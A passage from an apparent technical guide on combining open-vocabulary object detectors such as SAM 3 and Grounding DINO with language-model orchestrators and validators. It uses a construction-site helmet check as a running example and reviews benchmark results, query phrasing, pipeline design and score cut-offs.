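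A builder can fine-tune either kind. Fine-tuning an open-vocabulary detector makes it better at detecting the new classes but worse at detecting objects described in other words, as Robinson and colleagues note, so it's worth keeping the original weights too.

Fixed-class detectors are much faster than those that take a text query. On a T4, an older data-centre graphics card, a large RF-DETR took 15.6 milliseconds per image and the smallest Grounding DINO took 310, partly because RF-DETR ran in an optimised format that Grounding DINO did not support. The longer delay hardly matters when a language model then takes ten seconds to answer, but it rules out checking every frame of a live video.

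### What labelled examples buy

The best evidence comes from RF100-VL, the 100 specialist datasets on which Hamdi compared LLMSeg with SAM 3. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) picked datasets that a model cannot solve from the class names alone. Some names are acronyms or scientific terms, and others depend on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball. In the ten-shot test, a detector trains on a few images that contain ten labelled objects of each class. The whole collection, including the test images, averages about 2,400 labelled objects per class.

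The table gives AP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Carion and colleagues measured the SAM 3 rows, and Robinson and colleagues measured the rows that use every label. The 41.9 comes from *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (Yu, Sha and colleagues, 2026). Robicheaux and colleagues measured the rest.

| Labels for training | Detector | AP on RF100-VL |
|---|---|---|
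| None | SAM 3 | 15.2 |
| None | Grounding DINO | 15.7 |
| Ten per class | YOLOv8 small | 20.7 |
| Ten per class | Grounding DINO | 33.7 |
| Ten per class | SAM 3 | 36.5 |
| Ten per class | Grounding DINO, 2026 training method | 41.9 |
| A tenth of the training images | YOLOv8 medium | 42.5 |
| All | YOLO11 medium | 57.0 |
| All | Grounding DINO tiny | 62.3 |
| All | RF-DETR 2x-large | 63.5 |

Ten labels per class more than doubled the AP of both open-vocabulary detectors. YOLOv8 did much worse with the same labels, probably because Grounding DINO was pretrained on far more varied objects. *From Words to Wavelengths* (2025) reports a similar pattern on paired colour and thermal images. With five examples per class, adapted open-vocabulary detectors reached about 70 mAP@50, while the better of two detectors designed for such images reached 40.6. An open-vocabulary model is therefore the better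 starting point when labels are few, even if the finished system will only look for two classes.

The first few labels improve detection the most. On CD-FSOD, six datasets that include insects, cartoons and industrial defects, Yu and colleagues raised Grounding DINO's score from 20.8 with no labels to 34.9 with one per class, 45.0 with five and 47.9 with ten. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports that YOLO11's detection score on farm images rose from 32.4% with five images per class to 40.9% with fifteen, and that most of this gain came by ten.

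The gain from labelled examples also depends on how unusual the objects are. On the medical images in RF100-VL, detectors did very poorly without labels. Detic, an older open-vocabulary detector, scored 0.8, and Grounding DINO and OWLv2 each scored 2.1. Ten labels per class raised Grounding DINO to 18.3, and YOLO11 trained on every label reached about 50. On the more everyday classes of ODinW13, SAM 3 scored 61.0 without labels and only 71.8 with ten labels. The helmet task is probably closer to ODinW13 because helmets and people are everyday objects, although some of the heads are tiny.

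When every label is available, the choice of detector matters less, though small objects may be an exception. On small objects in RF100-VL, RF-DETR medium scored 36.2 and YOLO11 medium scored 7.3. On small objects in COCO, they scored 36.1 and 29.1, so some of the RF100-VL gap may come from how the YOLO models were set up. Both are worth testing for small targets such as heads on distant roofs.

The 2026 improvement, from 33.7 to 41.9, came from better training of the same pretrained model. Grounding DINO normally refines its candidate boxes through six layers in sequence. Yu and colleagues kept the first layer, ran the other five in parallel on its output and averaged all six predictions. They also froze the part that processes the image until progress stalled, then trained the whole model. Much of the gain probably comes from more ordinary techniques, because on CD-FSOD simple image variations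 and a self-adjusting learning rate already gave 47.1 of the final 47.9. Yu and colleagues used a second small labelled set to choose the best version of each model, so reproducing the method takes more than ten labels per class.

On 20 of the datasets, fine-tuned Grounding DINO scores 33.4, while the winner of the 2025 contest scored 50.4. *Foundational Few-Shot Object Detection Challenge at CVPR 2026* (Robicheaux, 2026) announced the 2026 contest, which closed on 31 May. The company Superb AI reports that the winning score was 53.9. Few builders would put in as much work as these entrants. The 2025 runner-up, for example, trained 50 times on each dataset, then had a language model correct the detector's class labels.

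Fine-tuned detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar pictures. Yu and colleagues mixed the test images of five unrelated datasets, so a detector fine-tuned on insects was also tested on cartoons and aerial photographs. Average precision fell with every training method, and fell further with fewer labels, because the detectors reported objects with high scores in images from the other datasets. A helmet detector trained on ten photographs from one site might likewise report helmets in a picture of the canteen, so the test set needs some pictures like that.

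If annotators label the helmets in a photograph but not the vests, ordinary training teaches the detector that vests are background. Robicheaux and colleagues changed the training to count a class as absent only where annotators had labelled it completely, which raised YOLOv8 small from 20.7 to 23.6. They also trained one model with ten different random seeds, and its AP on a single dataset had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A gap of two or three points between two detectors, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

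### Turning a request into noun phrases

"Worker breaking the safety rule" is short enough for SAM 3, but the detector isn't given the rule, and the image doesn't contain it. Carion and colleagues list other phrases that cause trouble, including words with two meanings ("mouse"), subjective descriptions ("cozy"), ideas that may have no visible counterpart ("brand identity") and objects with unclear boundaries, such as a mirror, which may or may not include its frame.

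The orchestrator therefore has to work out what the rule requires, name the visible objects involved and leave the relation between them to code or a validator. For the helmet task, the limits above suggest these verdicts, which a builder can check on a few dozen photographs:

| Phrase | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "person" | Good. It covers everyone, and later steps judge the helmets. |
| "hard hat" | Good. It names one object with a distinctive shape. |
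| "helmet" | Usable, but it also covers cycling and welding helmets. |
| "head" | Usable, though the box may or may not include the hat. |
| "worker" | Risky. It may leave out a visitor in ordinary clothes. |
| "PPE" | Poor. The acronym also covers boots and gloves. |
| "person without a helmet" | Poor. It describes an absence, and may return people who are wearing one. |
| "worker breaking the safety rule" | Unusable. It depends on a rule that the image does not show. |

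A better set of phrases can also fix errors in the later matching step. If the orchestrator also queries the detector for "head", the matching rule can require the helmet to overlap the head, so the woman carrying hers under her arm no longer passes. This requires a third query, and heads are harder to detect than people. To keep the wording the same between runs, the builder can put the tested phrases in the tool schema and tell the orchestrator to choose from them.

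Longer queries don't reliably improve detection, even for language models. When Robicheaux and colleagues replaced class names with full annotation instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AP fell from 11.6 to 4.5, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 5.6 to 7.6. But labelled examples can improve the wording. *DetPO* (2026) optimises a language model's detection prompt without access to the model's weights, and reports that general-purpose models prompted this way beat specialist detectors that had no fine-tuning.

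An example box sometimes works better than a phrase. SAM 3 also accepts a box around one object and then looks for similar objects in the same image. On COCO images that contain the object, Carion and colleagues measured an AP of 58.8 with the phrase alone and 76.8 with one example box alone. An orchestrator could draw such a box around the clearest hard hat in a photograph, but its box would be less accurate than those in the experiment, which came from the correct annotations. Examples from other images did not help MQ-GLIP, a detector that accepts text and example pictures. Robicheaux and colleagues found that it scored 12.2 on RF100-VL both with class names alone and with ten-shot examples added.

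When a query fails, the builder needs to know whether the phrase or the image caused the failure. Robicheaux and colleagues suggest training a detector that uses words and one that doesn't on the same few labelled examples, then comparing them. On their medical datasets, Detic, which uses class names, scored 8.5 and YOLOv8 medium, which doesn't, scored 16.0, although the two were about equal overall. This suggests that the medical class names were unhelpful. If both detectors do badly, the objects are probably hard to see.

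Results also depend on which language model directs the detector. Carion and colleagues gave several language models the same instructions for writing SAM 3's query phrases. On ReasonSeg, a benchmark of indirect requests, the mean IoU was 62.2 with the small Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 77.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also inspected the masks and tried again, so better phrasing may explain only part of the difference.

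### Letting the language model name the objects

When nobody can say in advance what to look for, a language model can choose the detector's query. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues show an image to a small version of Google's Gemma 3 with the prompt "List the objects that you see in this image" (*LLM-Guided Agentic Object Detection for Open-World Understanding*, 2025). YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, then returns boxes for the objects Gemma names. The user gives no list of classes, and neither model is trained on the task. The user can change what the system looks for by changing the prompt. In a scene with people, chairs and cars, a request for moving vehicles returned only a bicycle.

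Freely chosen names are hard to score, because the model may write "worker" where the annotators wrote "person". Mumcu and colleagues therefore score boxes and names separately. Class-agnostic average precision (CAAP) is average precision computed from the boxes alone. Semantic naming average precision (SNAP) uses only the names. It converts them and the true labels into vectors with the CLIP model, and counts a name as correct if its vector is similar enough to that of a true label not already matched to another name. Suppose the true labels are "person" and "hard hat" and the model lists "worker", "helmet" and "crane". The first two would probably match at a lenient threshold, and "crane" would count as an error even if the photograph contains one.

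| Dataset | CAAP, IoU 0.50–0.60 | CAAP, IoU 0.85–0.95 | SNAP, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| LVIS | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| COCO-OOD | 0.61 | 0.26 | no labels |

COCO-OOD contains 504 images with 1,655 objects outside COCO's classes, and published results on it exist for other detectors. The system reached an AP of 0.59, against 0.47 for UN-DETR, the best of the detectors built to find unknown objects, and 0.26 for Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO was more precise than the system (0.83 against 0.69) but found far fewer of the objects (recall of 0.28 against 0.71).

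The comparison leaves out YOLO-World with a long fixed word list, so it does not show how much Gemma's names contributed. If the language model omits a name, the detector does not search for that kind of object and can miss every instance. This matters in safety checks, where a fixed list is safer for items such as helmets. Letting the model choose the names works better for finding unexpected objects, such as a cardboard box lying on the ground in a surveillance video, which the system found and a fixed-class detector missed.

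### Finding the fields of a cheque

A general detector can fail to find an object even when the object has a clear name. Halder, Tong and Wu (2025), in *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)*, wanted to find nine fields on bank cheques, including the date, the payer and the signature. They had no large labelled set to train on because real cheques are confidential. When they sent "payer name" to OWLv2, it boxed text and markings all over the cheque. Their system instead sends a broad query, "check fields" or "texts", and collects boxes around nearly everything. GPT-4 then identifies the right one.

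For every field except the signature, GPT-4 first reads the whole cheque and writes out what each field contains, for example that the payer is Jane Miller. This is the reference text. The program cuts out the candidate boxes, stacks them in a numbered column, and has GPT-4 read each one. The program then compares each reading with the reference text using the character error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I count the substituted, missing and extra characters and N is the length of the reference. If GPT-4 reads a box as "Jane Mller 204", the reading has one missing character and four extra, so its rate is 5/11, or 0.45.

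Crops with an error rate below about 0.8 go to another GPT-4 call, which sees the box drawn on the cheque and accepts or rejects it. This check is needed because the payer's name can also appear in the signature. The system then picks the accepted box with the lowest error rate. Signatures are often illegible, so GPT-4 finds the signature by picking from numbered boxes drawn on the cheque. A second call accepts the choice or removes it from the list before the next attempt.

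The baseline was LLM-Optic, an earlier system in which a language model shortens the request, Grounding DINO proposes numbered boxes and a multimodal model picks one. On 110 cheques from public websites, CFD-Agent had a mean IoU of 0.70, against 0.36 for LLM-Optic, and 79.6% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5, against 37.4%. This gap was largest for the payee's name, at 76.8% against 10.5%. LLM-Optic's numbers overlap in crowded parts of the image, a problem that CFD-Agent's stacked crops avoid. The gap was smaller for signatures, where both systems use numbered boxes, at 78.1% against 56.2%, which suggests that matching the text accounts for much of the improvement.

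Halder and colleagues developed the system on five of the 110 cheques and did not compare it with a fine-tuned detector. With the vague query, OWLv2 also sometimes boxed only part of the amount written out in words, an error that the later steps cannot fix. As a result, 93.9% of boxes for that field reached an IoU of 0.25 but only 69.7% reached 0.5. Halder and colleagues propose using the system to label cheques automatically and then training a faster detector on those labels.

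### Setting the cut-off when a later check removes false boxes

When a validator follows, the cut-off can be low, as long as it does not pass on more boxes than the validator can handle. Halder and colleagues set theirs between 0.001 and 0.03, which kept the important fields and usually left fewer than 80 boxes per cheque. Sriram and colleagues used 0.15 for construction video. A builder cannot copy these numbers, because each detector has its own scale of scores and fine-tuning can shift it. The following procedure finds a suitable value:

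1. Run the detector on the set-aside images with a cut-off near zero. For each real object, record the highest score of any box that overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5, or zero if there is none.

2. Sort these scores and choose the one that keeps the desired share of objects. With 100 objects and a target recall of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th highest score. If more than five objects have a score of zero, no cut-off will reach the target, and the phrase or the detector has to change.

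3. Delete duplicates and impossible boxes with simple rules before the check. Halder and colleagues removed boxes that overlapped a higher-scoring one with an IoU above 0.4, along with boxes that covered more than a quarter of the cheque or measured under 12 pixels on a side. On a building site, the overlap rule needs a higher limit, or it will delete workers standing behind one another.

4. Count the remaining boxes per image and test the validator with that many. GPT-4 read the cheque crops less accurately in long stacks, so the system sends at most seven at a time.

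Each phrase in the detector's query needs its own score cut-off. In the helmet task, the cut-off should be low for "person" and considerably higher for "helmet". An extra "person" box adds one more check by the validator, but an extra "helmet" box can hide a violation. If a yellow bucket that scores 0.10 as a helmet passes the cut-off and overlaps a bareheaded man, the matching rule treats him as wearing a helmet, and he is never sent to the validator. A missed helmet only sends a properly equipped worker to the validator, which can reject the false alarm.

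## Ordering the work: fixed pipeline or open loop

In a fixed pipeline, ordinary code decides which model runs next, and every image goes through the same steps. In an open loop, the orchestrator reads each result and decides whether to call the same tool again, call a different one or answer. In the helmet example, a loop could have revisited the matching rule's mistake about the woman carrying her helmet. But a loop also makes more calls, behaves less predictably and has more chances to accept a wrong result.

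### A fixed order that ends in a choice

Luo, Chen and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, describe GroundingAgent, which finds the one object that a phrase such as "the white chair by the fireplace" refers to. It combines existing models without any training for the task, in this order:

1. Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a small multimodal model, writes a caption for the whole image.
2. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that works only with text here, reads the phrase and the caption and lists the kinds of object the phrase might mean.
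3. YOLO-World looks for each kind. The program removes duplicate boxes and any box that covers less than 2.5% of the image, and keeps at most ten.
4. Llama describes each remaining box, using a copy of the image with the box outlined in red and the background blurred.
5. DeepSeek-V3 reads the phrase, the caption, the box's coordinates and its description, reasons step by step, and decides whether the box is the right one.

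The model that makes the final choice never sees the image. Each phrase in the three RefCOCO datasets describes one object in an everyday photograph. On these datasets, the chosen box had an IoU above 0.5 with the correct box 65.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the best earlier system without task-specific training.

Luo and colleagues also found that the right box was among the candidates 93.8% of the time. The last two steps therefore picked the right box in about 69% of those cases (65.1 / 93.8). Grounding DINO raised the 93.8% to 98.2%, but if the last two steps still chose correctly at the same rate, final accuracy would rise only to about 68%. Most of the loss happens after detection, and because the order is fixed, the system can't go back for a better description.

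Luo and colleagues blame the descriptions. When they replaced the description of the correct object with the request itself, accuracy rose to 90.6%. But the chooser then only had to notice that one description repeated the request, so the result shows that it can match text but is little evidence of how it would do with a better description written by a model. Changing the chooser is a fairer test. On the RefCOCO test images crowded with people, DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.3%, its reasoning version DeepSeek-R1 75.9% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 55.0%. Additional training in reasoning raised the small model's score to 59.7%.

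Qwen2.5-VL, which predicts the coordinates directly, did much better on the same datasets, averaging 90.3%. Carion and colleagues note that nearly all multimodal language models have trained on the RefCOCO boxes, so the comparison favours Qwen. Even so, the gap leaves little reason to use GroundingAgent for ordinary photographs.

The fixed rules would also cause trouble on the building site. In a photograph of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels, 2.5% of the area is 48,000 pixels, exactly the size of the box around the man at the mixer. He would only just be kept, and the man on the roof would be discarded before any model had described him.

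### Four roles and one shared record

*AgentDet* (2026) describes a system for detecting objects whose classes have few or no labelled examples. The system divides the work among four roles, which exchange results through a shared record called a blackboard. The Scout compares crops of the image with the class names and records which classes seem to be present. The Pinner searches a library of image fragments for ones that resemble parts of the new image, and adds the matches to the record. The Judge, the only role that needs training, is a language model with an image encoder. It reads both sets of notes, writes the bounding boxes and revises them. The Curator maintains the library and adds only fragments that pass a consistency check.

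The roles are fixed, but they don't have to run in a strict sequence. A version that ran the same four roles one after another had comparable detection quality but took 73% longer to process images and 156% longer to train, so the shared record mainly made the system faster. Updating the library made more difference to accuracy. With five labelled examples per new class on one part of PASCAL VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, the system scored 68.5 with updates and 64.6 with a library that was built once and never updated.

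With one example per class on the same images, *AgentDet* reports 56.5 mAP, against 54.1 for the best earlier method in the comparison. On the harder COCO test, the system scored 9.4 without any examples, against 7.2 for LLMDet, an open-vocabulary detector. With thirty examples, it scored 37.5 against LLMDet's 37.8. These scores are low partly because the test is meant to measure learning from very few examples, so the system does not use a detector already trained on a huge image collection. A builder without that restriction could use SAM 3, which scores 56.4 on COCO without fine-tuning. The Judge is also slow, handling about one object per second on a data-centre processor.

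### Letting the language model see its own boxes

In *Seg-Agent*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the language model find the object and use a segmentation model only to outline it. They argue that a model reasoning purely in text cannot compare its coordinates with the picture. Their system therefore draws the boxes on the image and shows them to the model again, following three stages in a fixed order.

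In the generation stage, the program makes several altered copies of the image, such as mirrored or rescaled ones, and Qwen2.5-VL draws a box on each. Code then converts the boxes to coordinates in the original image. In a mirrored copy of the site photograph, the man at the mixer would stand between pixels 800 and 960 instead of 640 and 800, and subtracting the mirrored positions from the image width of 1,600 pixels gives the original ones. The program removes boxes that nearly coincide and keeps the rest as competing candidates.

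In the selection stage, the program numbers the competing boxes and draws them on the original image, and the model picks one. In the refinement stage, the program shows the model the chosen box on the image, and the model can move its edges. SAM 2, a predecessor of SAM 3 that takes boxes and points instead of phrases, then turns the box into a mask.

Beyond the use Hao and colleagues make of them, the altered copies could provide a rough confidence score for a language model's boxes, which usually come without trustworthy scores. The score would be the number of copies that led to nearly the same box. A builder would need to check it on labelled images, since a model can make the same mistake on every copy.

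Hao and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of systems trained for the task. Their benchmark has only 244 image-and-instruction pairs, 40 of which need reasoning, so a single image can move the reasoning score by 2.5 points. Another weakness is that nothing checks the refined box before SAM 2 uses it. In Hamdi's LLMSeg tests, self-correction made about half of the models less accurate, so anyone who copies the three stages should measure accuracy after each one and drop the last if it lowers accuracy.

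### How SAM 3 Agent works

SAM 3 Agent, which Carion and colleagues built around their detector, is the clearest example of an open loop. The orchestrator receives the image, the request and four tools. One sends SAM 3 a short noun phrase. Another shows the returned masks one at a time for inspection. A third returns chosen masks as the final answer, and the fourth reports that nothing in the image matches. On each turn the orchestrator writes its reasoning and one tool call, and the surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation.

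Carion and colleagues show a complete run with Qwen2.5-VL 72B as the orchestrator. The request is to find "the stronger Mario" in a piece of pixel art arranged like an equation. The orchestrator first sends the phrase "stronger Mario", and SAM 3 finds nothing. The program suggests trying a different phrase, perhaps a simpler and more general one. The orchestrator tries "Mario", which also returns nothing, and then "pixel character", which returns four masks. The program draws the numbered masks on the image, and the orchestrator picks number 2 and ends the run.

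Numbering the masks means the orchestrator never has to write coordinates, which avoids the format and precision problems of direct prediction. It also lets the orchestrator look at the picture while making the final choice, which GroundingAgent's chooser cannot do.

Each new phrase sent to the phrase tool deletes the masks from the one before, so every mask in the answer has to come from a single phrase. One phrase is enough for the helmet request, because the orchestrator could send "person" and select the bareheaded people. It would judge the woman from the whole picture instead of relying on the position of a helmet's centre. At a cut-off of 0.5, though, SAM 3 would not return the man on the roof, so the orchestrator could not select him unless another phrase gave him a higher score. A request for bareheaded workers and unattended ladders together would need two runs.

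A loop also needs a limit on turns, because a model can keep rephrasing a request that has no answer. Hamdi's reproduction, which has three tools and omits the one for inspecting masks separately, stops after eight rounds. It rarely came close to that limit, averaging 2.4 rounds and 1.4 passes of SAM 3 with Gemini 3.7 Flash on the ReasonSeg validation images. If every image needed at least one pass, then at least 60% needed exactly one, and the remaining round was the final selection. On most images, the open loop therefore ran as a short pipeline of one phrase and one choice. A run limited to a single phrase would show how much the retries add.

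### Results with different orchestrators

The table shows three of Carion and colleagues' tests of SAM 3 Agent. ReasonSeg has indirect requests, OmniLabel has free-form descriptions that may match several objects or none, and RefCOCOg has written descriptions of one object. The RefCOCOg column uses cumulative IoU (cIoU), which is the total shared area over all images divided by the total combined area, so large objects count for more.

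| Orchestrator | ReasonSeg test, mean IoU | OmniLabel descriptions, AP | RefCOCOg validation, cIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.0 | 36.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.1 | 32.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 70.2 | 40.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70.8 | 42.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Thinking | 73.7 | 48.4 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 45.3 | 73.4 |

Qwen3-VL 8B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored within a point of the nine times larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B on ReasonSeg. Llama 4 Maverick scored much higher than the smallest model on RefCOCOg but lower on OmniLabel, so performance on one benchmark is a poor basis for choosing an orchestrator for another kind of request.

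These models date from 2025. In 2026, Hamdi repeated the ReasonSeg validation test with three newer Google models. Gemma 4 31B reached a mean IoU of 73.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 72.4. All three scored below the 77.0 that Carion and colleagues reported for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because Hamdi's reproduction has fewer tools and a low turn limit. The small spread among the three suggests that a better orchestrator adds little once it can pick a sensible phrase and the right mask, since SAM 3 draws the masks either way.

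That makes a cheap orchestrator attractive. Hamdi estimates that 1,000 images cost $6.40 with Gemma 4 31B, $8.30 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and $17.50 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, excluding reasoning tokens. Gemma was the slowest, taking a median of 27 seconds per image, compared with 11 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### SAM 3 alone and under an agent

Hamdi also ran SAM 3 without an orchestrator on the same images, passing it each request unchanged. The first three rows below use Gemini 3.7 Flash as the orchestrator, and the others use Gemma 4 31B.

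| Test | Average words per request | Measure | SAM 3 alone | SAM 3 Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSeg validation | 18.3 | cIoU | 9.9 | 62.0 |
| RefCOCOg validation | 8.5 | cIoU | 40.0 | 76.5 |
| RefCOCO+ validation | 3.6 | cIoU | 33.6 | 68.4 |
| LVIS | 1.4 | cgF1 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| LVIS | 1.4 | box AP | 69.1 | 56.2 |
| COCO | 1.2 | cgF1 | 52.4 | 49.9 |
| COCO | 1.2 | box AP | 68.0 | 48.9 |

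The orchestrator does two jobs in the upper rows. For ReasonSeg, it turns a question into the name of an object. For RefCOCO+, the object is usually easy to name, but the request singles out one of several similar things, so the orchestrator has to choose among the masks. This is why the gain on RefCOCO+ is so large even though its requests average fewer than four words. In LVIS and COCO, the request is already a class name and the right answer is every instance of that class, so neither job is needed.

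The results on OmniLabel fit this pattern. Carion and colleagues used the agent only for the benchmark's free-form descriptions and left the plain category names to SAM 3 alone. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent scored 53.8 AP on short descriptions, slightly below the 54.4 of REAL, the best earlier system. On long descriptions it scored 37.7, against 25.5 for REAL.

An orchestrator can't repair a detector that doesn't recognise the objects. SAM 3 does poorly on the medical and industrial images in RF100-VL, and Hamdi points out that the agent inherits this weakness because it relies on SAM 3's masks. MedSAM-3 Agent addresses this by using a version of SAM 3 fine-tuned on medical images, while keeping a language model in the loop.

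### Does the loop really lose 19 points on plain categories?

The fall in COCO box AP from 68.0 to 48.9 probably overstates the harm, since cgF1 fell by only 2.5 points. On LVIS, AP fell by 13 points while cgF1 rose slightly. A detector gains AP by keeping doubtful boxes at the bottom of a long list, but the agent discards them. The agent's final tool call also returns only mask numbers, so the remaining boxes can't be ranked unless the evaluation carries over SAM 3's scores.

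An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Ten workers appear in a set of photographs. SAM 3 returns twelve boxes, eight correct ones with the highest scores, then four wrong ones. Its AP is 8 / 10 = 0.80. Its F1, twice the number of correct boxes divided by the number of reported boxes plus actual workers, is 16 / 22 = 0.73. An agent then keeps seven of the correct boxes and one wrong one, but discards the scores. F1 rises to 14 / 18 = 0.78. The order of the boxes is now arbitrary, so AP is about precision times recall, or 0.875 × 0.70 = 0.61. That is 19 points lower, although the reported list is better.

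If the agent had kept SAM 3's scores, with the wrong box still ranked last, its AP would have been 0.70. In this case, about half of the drop comes from the missing scores and half from the correct box the agent discarded.

Hamdi's mask results show the same pattern. On COCO images that contain the object, the agent's pmF1 rose from 57.6 to 58.6 while its mask AP fell from 59.2 to 42.0. On LVIS, pmF1 rose from 58.0 to 62.4 and mask AP fell from 62.2 to 50.9. SAM 3 drew the masks in both systems, so less accurate edges cannot be the reason. Ranking and discarded candidates probably explain most of the AP loss, but the evidence is thin because AP was computed on only a few dozen images per dataset and pmF1 on a much larger sample. Attaching SAM 3's original scores to the agent's chosen masks and recomputing AP would show whether this explanation is right.

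Losing the ranking doesn't matter to a site manager who reads a finished list of workers without hard hats. But a developer who wants to apply a low score cut-off and then a validator should save every mask that SAM 3 proposes, with its score, before the orchestrator makes its selection.

### When the object is not there

The agent does have a weakness on plain categories, which does not show in the nearly unchanged cgF1. The image-level correlation, cgF1 divided by pmF1, fell from 0.86 to 0.82 on LVIS and from 0.91 to 0.85 on COCO. The orchestrator chose better masks when an image contained a match, but was worse at judging whether it did, even though it had a tool for reporting that nothing matched.

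The retries are a plausible cause. When a phrase finds nothing, the program prompts the orchestrator to try a more general one, which is more likely to match something similar but wrong. Suppose each phrase has a 5% chance of a false match when the object is absent, independently of the others. The chance of a false report is then 5% with one phrase, but 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three. Retrying found the pixel-art Mario, but it can also produce a report of a bareheaded worker on a site where everyone wears a helmet.

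Results on OmniLabel show a similar drawback with stronger orchestrators. Its AP on descriptions can be computed over all descriptions or only those with a match in the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.8 on the matching descriptions and 45.3 on all of them, a loss of 18.5 points. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost only 6.1 points, but it started from a much lower score.

One remedy is to make retries depend on the request. If the first phrase is a plain class name and SAM 3's estimated probability that the class is present is close to zero, the program can end the run and report no detections. If the phrase was the orchestrator's translation of an indirect request, the wording may have caused the failure, and a second phrase is worth trying. The limit on phrases can then be tuned on the set-aside images, counting both the objects found and the false alarms on empty photographs.

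### Teaching the segmenter to follow instructions

SAM3-I removes the orchestrator by training SAM 3 itself to follow instructions, so a request such as "the worker standing on the roof" goes straight to the model that draws the masks. The argument for this is that a noun phrase such as "person" does not distinguish the man on the roof from the other five workers, so the orchestrator has to pick him out afterwards by looking at numbered masks. A segmenter that can follow the full request avoids the second look and any retries, and it can still give each mask a score.

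X-SAM, an older system that trained a small language model and a mask decoder to follow instructions, did better than SAM 3 Agent on RefCOCO and RefCOCOg but worse on ReasonSeg. It reached a cIoU of 85.1 on RefCOCO validation and 83.9 on RefCOCOg test, while the best SAM 3 Agent results that Carion and colleagues report on those sets are 75.5 and 74.0. On the ReasonSeg test, X-SAM had a mean IoU of 57.8 and the agent 74.0, although X-SAM had trained on ReasonSeg's training images and the agent hadn't.

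Carion and colleagues suspect that systems trained on RefCOCO learn its annotators' habits. They examined the cases where SAM 3 Agent's mask overlapped poorly with the reference mask and attributed most of them to errors or quirks in the reference. This explanation favours their own system, but it would also account for the reversal, since habits learned from annotators would not help with unfamiliar questions. These results don't directly measure SAM3-I, which starts from a much stronger segmenter than X-SAM did.

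Training the segmenter suits a builder who needs fast answers to varied requests that describe visible things. SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash took more than five times as long per image as SAM 3 alone. An orchestrator still has the advantage when requests depend on knowledge outside the image, such as the site's safety rules, because a builder can add a new rule to the prompt without collecting masks. It also leaves a record of the phrases it sent and the masks it rejected, unlike a single pass through a trained segmenter.

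### A fixed order with a way out

A system can get most of the benefits of a loop by following a fixed order and opening a loop only for particular images. Cost affects the choice less than one might expect. For 10,000 site photographs a day, SAM 3 Agent with Gemini 3.7 Flash costs about $83 at Hamdi's rates, close to the $86 for a hosted SAM 3 with two phrases, because the agent averages only 1.4 passes per image. The $83 is a minimum and comes from images that mostly have one target, so a crowded site would probably cost more. The difference in time is larger. The agent would take about 31 hours to process the photographs one after another, nearly three times as long as SAM 3 with two phrases on one local card.

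On the building site, the fixed part would be the two phrases and the matching rule. Code can then check for signs that the rule failed. A helmet on a standing worker's head lies near the top of the person's box, so if the matched helmet's centre is in the lower three quarters, the photograph goes to the loop. That test would have flagged the photograph of the woman carrying her helmet. Photographs with a person scored between, say, 0.3 and 0.6 could also go to the loop, which would catch the man on the roof as long as the detector's cut-off is low enough to return him. If 5% of photographs go to the loop, the agent adds about $4 a day to the cost.

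The condition of the image can also determine which steps run. *Detect in Any Scene* (Yin, 2026) describes DetAS, in which a multimodal language model decides whether and how to restore a degraded image, chooses among detectors specialised for different domains, and reasons about each object to reconcile their results. An extended version uses a small set of labelled images to build up experience of which decisions work at each step. The extra steps might help with a photograph taken in rain or at dusk, but they would delay the results for a clear one without changing the detected boxes.

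For every image that reaches the loop, the program should save each phrase, each set of numbered masks and the reason the run ended. When a fixed pipeline gives two different answers for one photograph, there are few places to look for the cause, but in a loop the first phrase may have differed, and every later step depends on it.

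## Adding validators and working out what they gain

A validator can check whether each reported box is right, or whether the detector has missed anything. Checking for missed objects can start a new search and so raise recall. Checking boxes can only remove or relabel them, so it could not recover the woman carrying her helmet in the invented photograph.

*SPARROW* (2026) describes a system that marks objects in video, in which a language-guided filter picks from a set of proposed boxes. The filter cannot recover an object that no box overlaps, so before adding one, a builder should measure what share of the real objects have at least one overlapping box. When a language model proposed a single box in *SPARROW*'s test, that share was 50% at an IoU of 0.5, and no filter could have raised it.

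*Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (2025) describes a check for omissions that takes little compute. The system looks for particular components, such as a licence plate. It accepts only detector boxes that score above 0.6, and asks a language model only about the components that have no accepted box. This works because the system's builder knows which components to expect. Nobody knows in advance how many workers without helmets a site photograph contains, so the validator has to examine the whole picture, with the reported boxes drawn on it, and judge whether the detector missed anyone.

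False alarms from such a check do little harm if they only trigger another search. Suppose the detector misses a worker in 10 of 200 photographs. If the check notices 8 of these and wrongly reports an omission in 10% of the other 190, it sends 27 photographs back to the detector, 19 of them needlessly. Any new boxes should also go through the box check, or those 19 searches will add false reports.

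### When removing boxes raises F1

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real objects, and a detector with a low cut-off returns 900 correct boxes and 600 false ones. The validator keeps 95% of the correct boxes and rejects 80% of the false ones. The table also shows a weaker validator, and the original validator applied to the output of a more precise detector.

| Case | Correct boxes | False boxes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
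|---|---|---|---|---|---|
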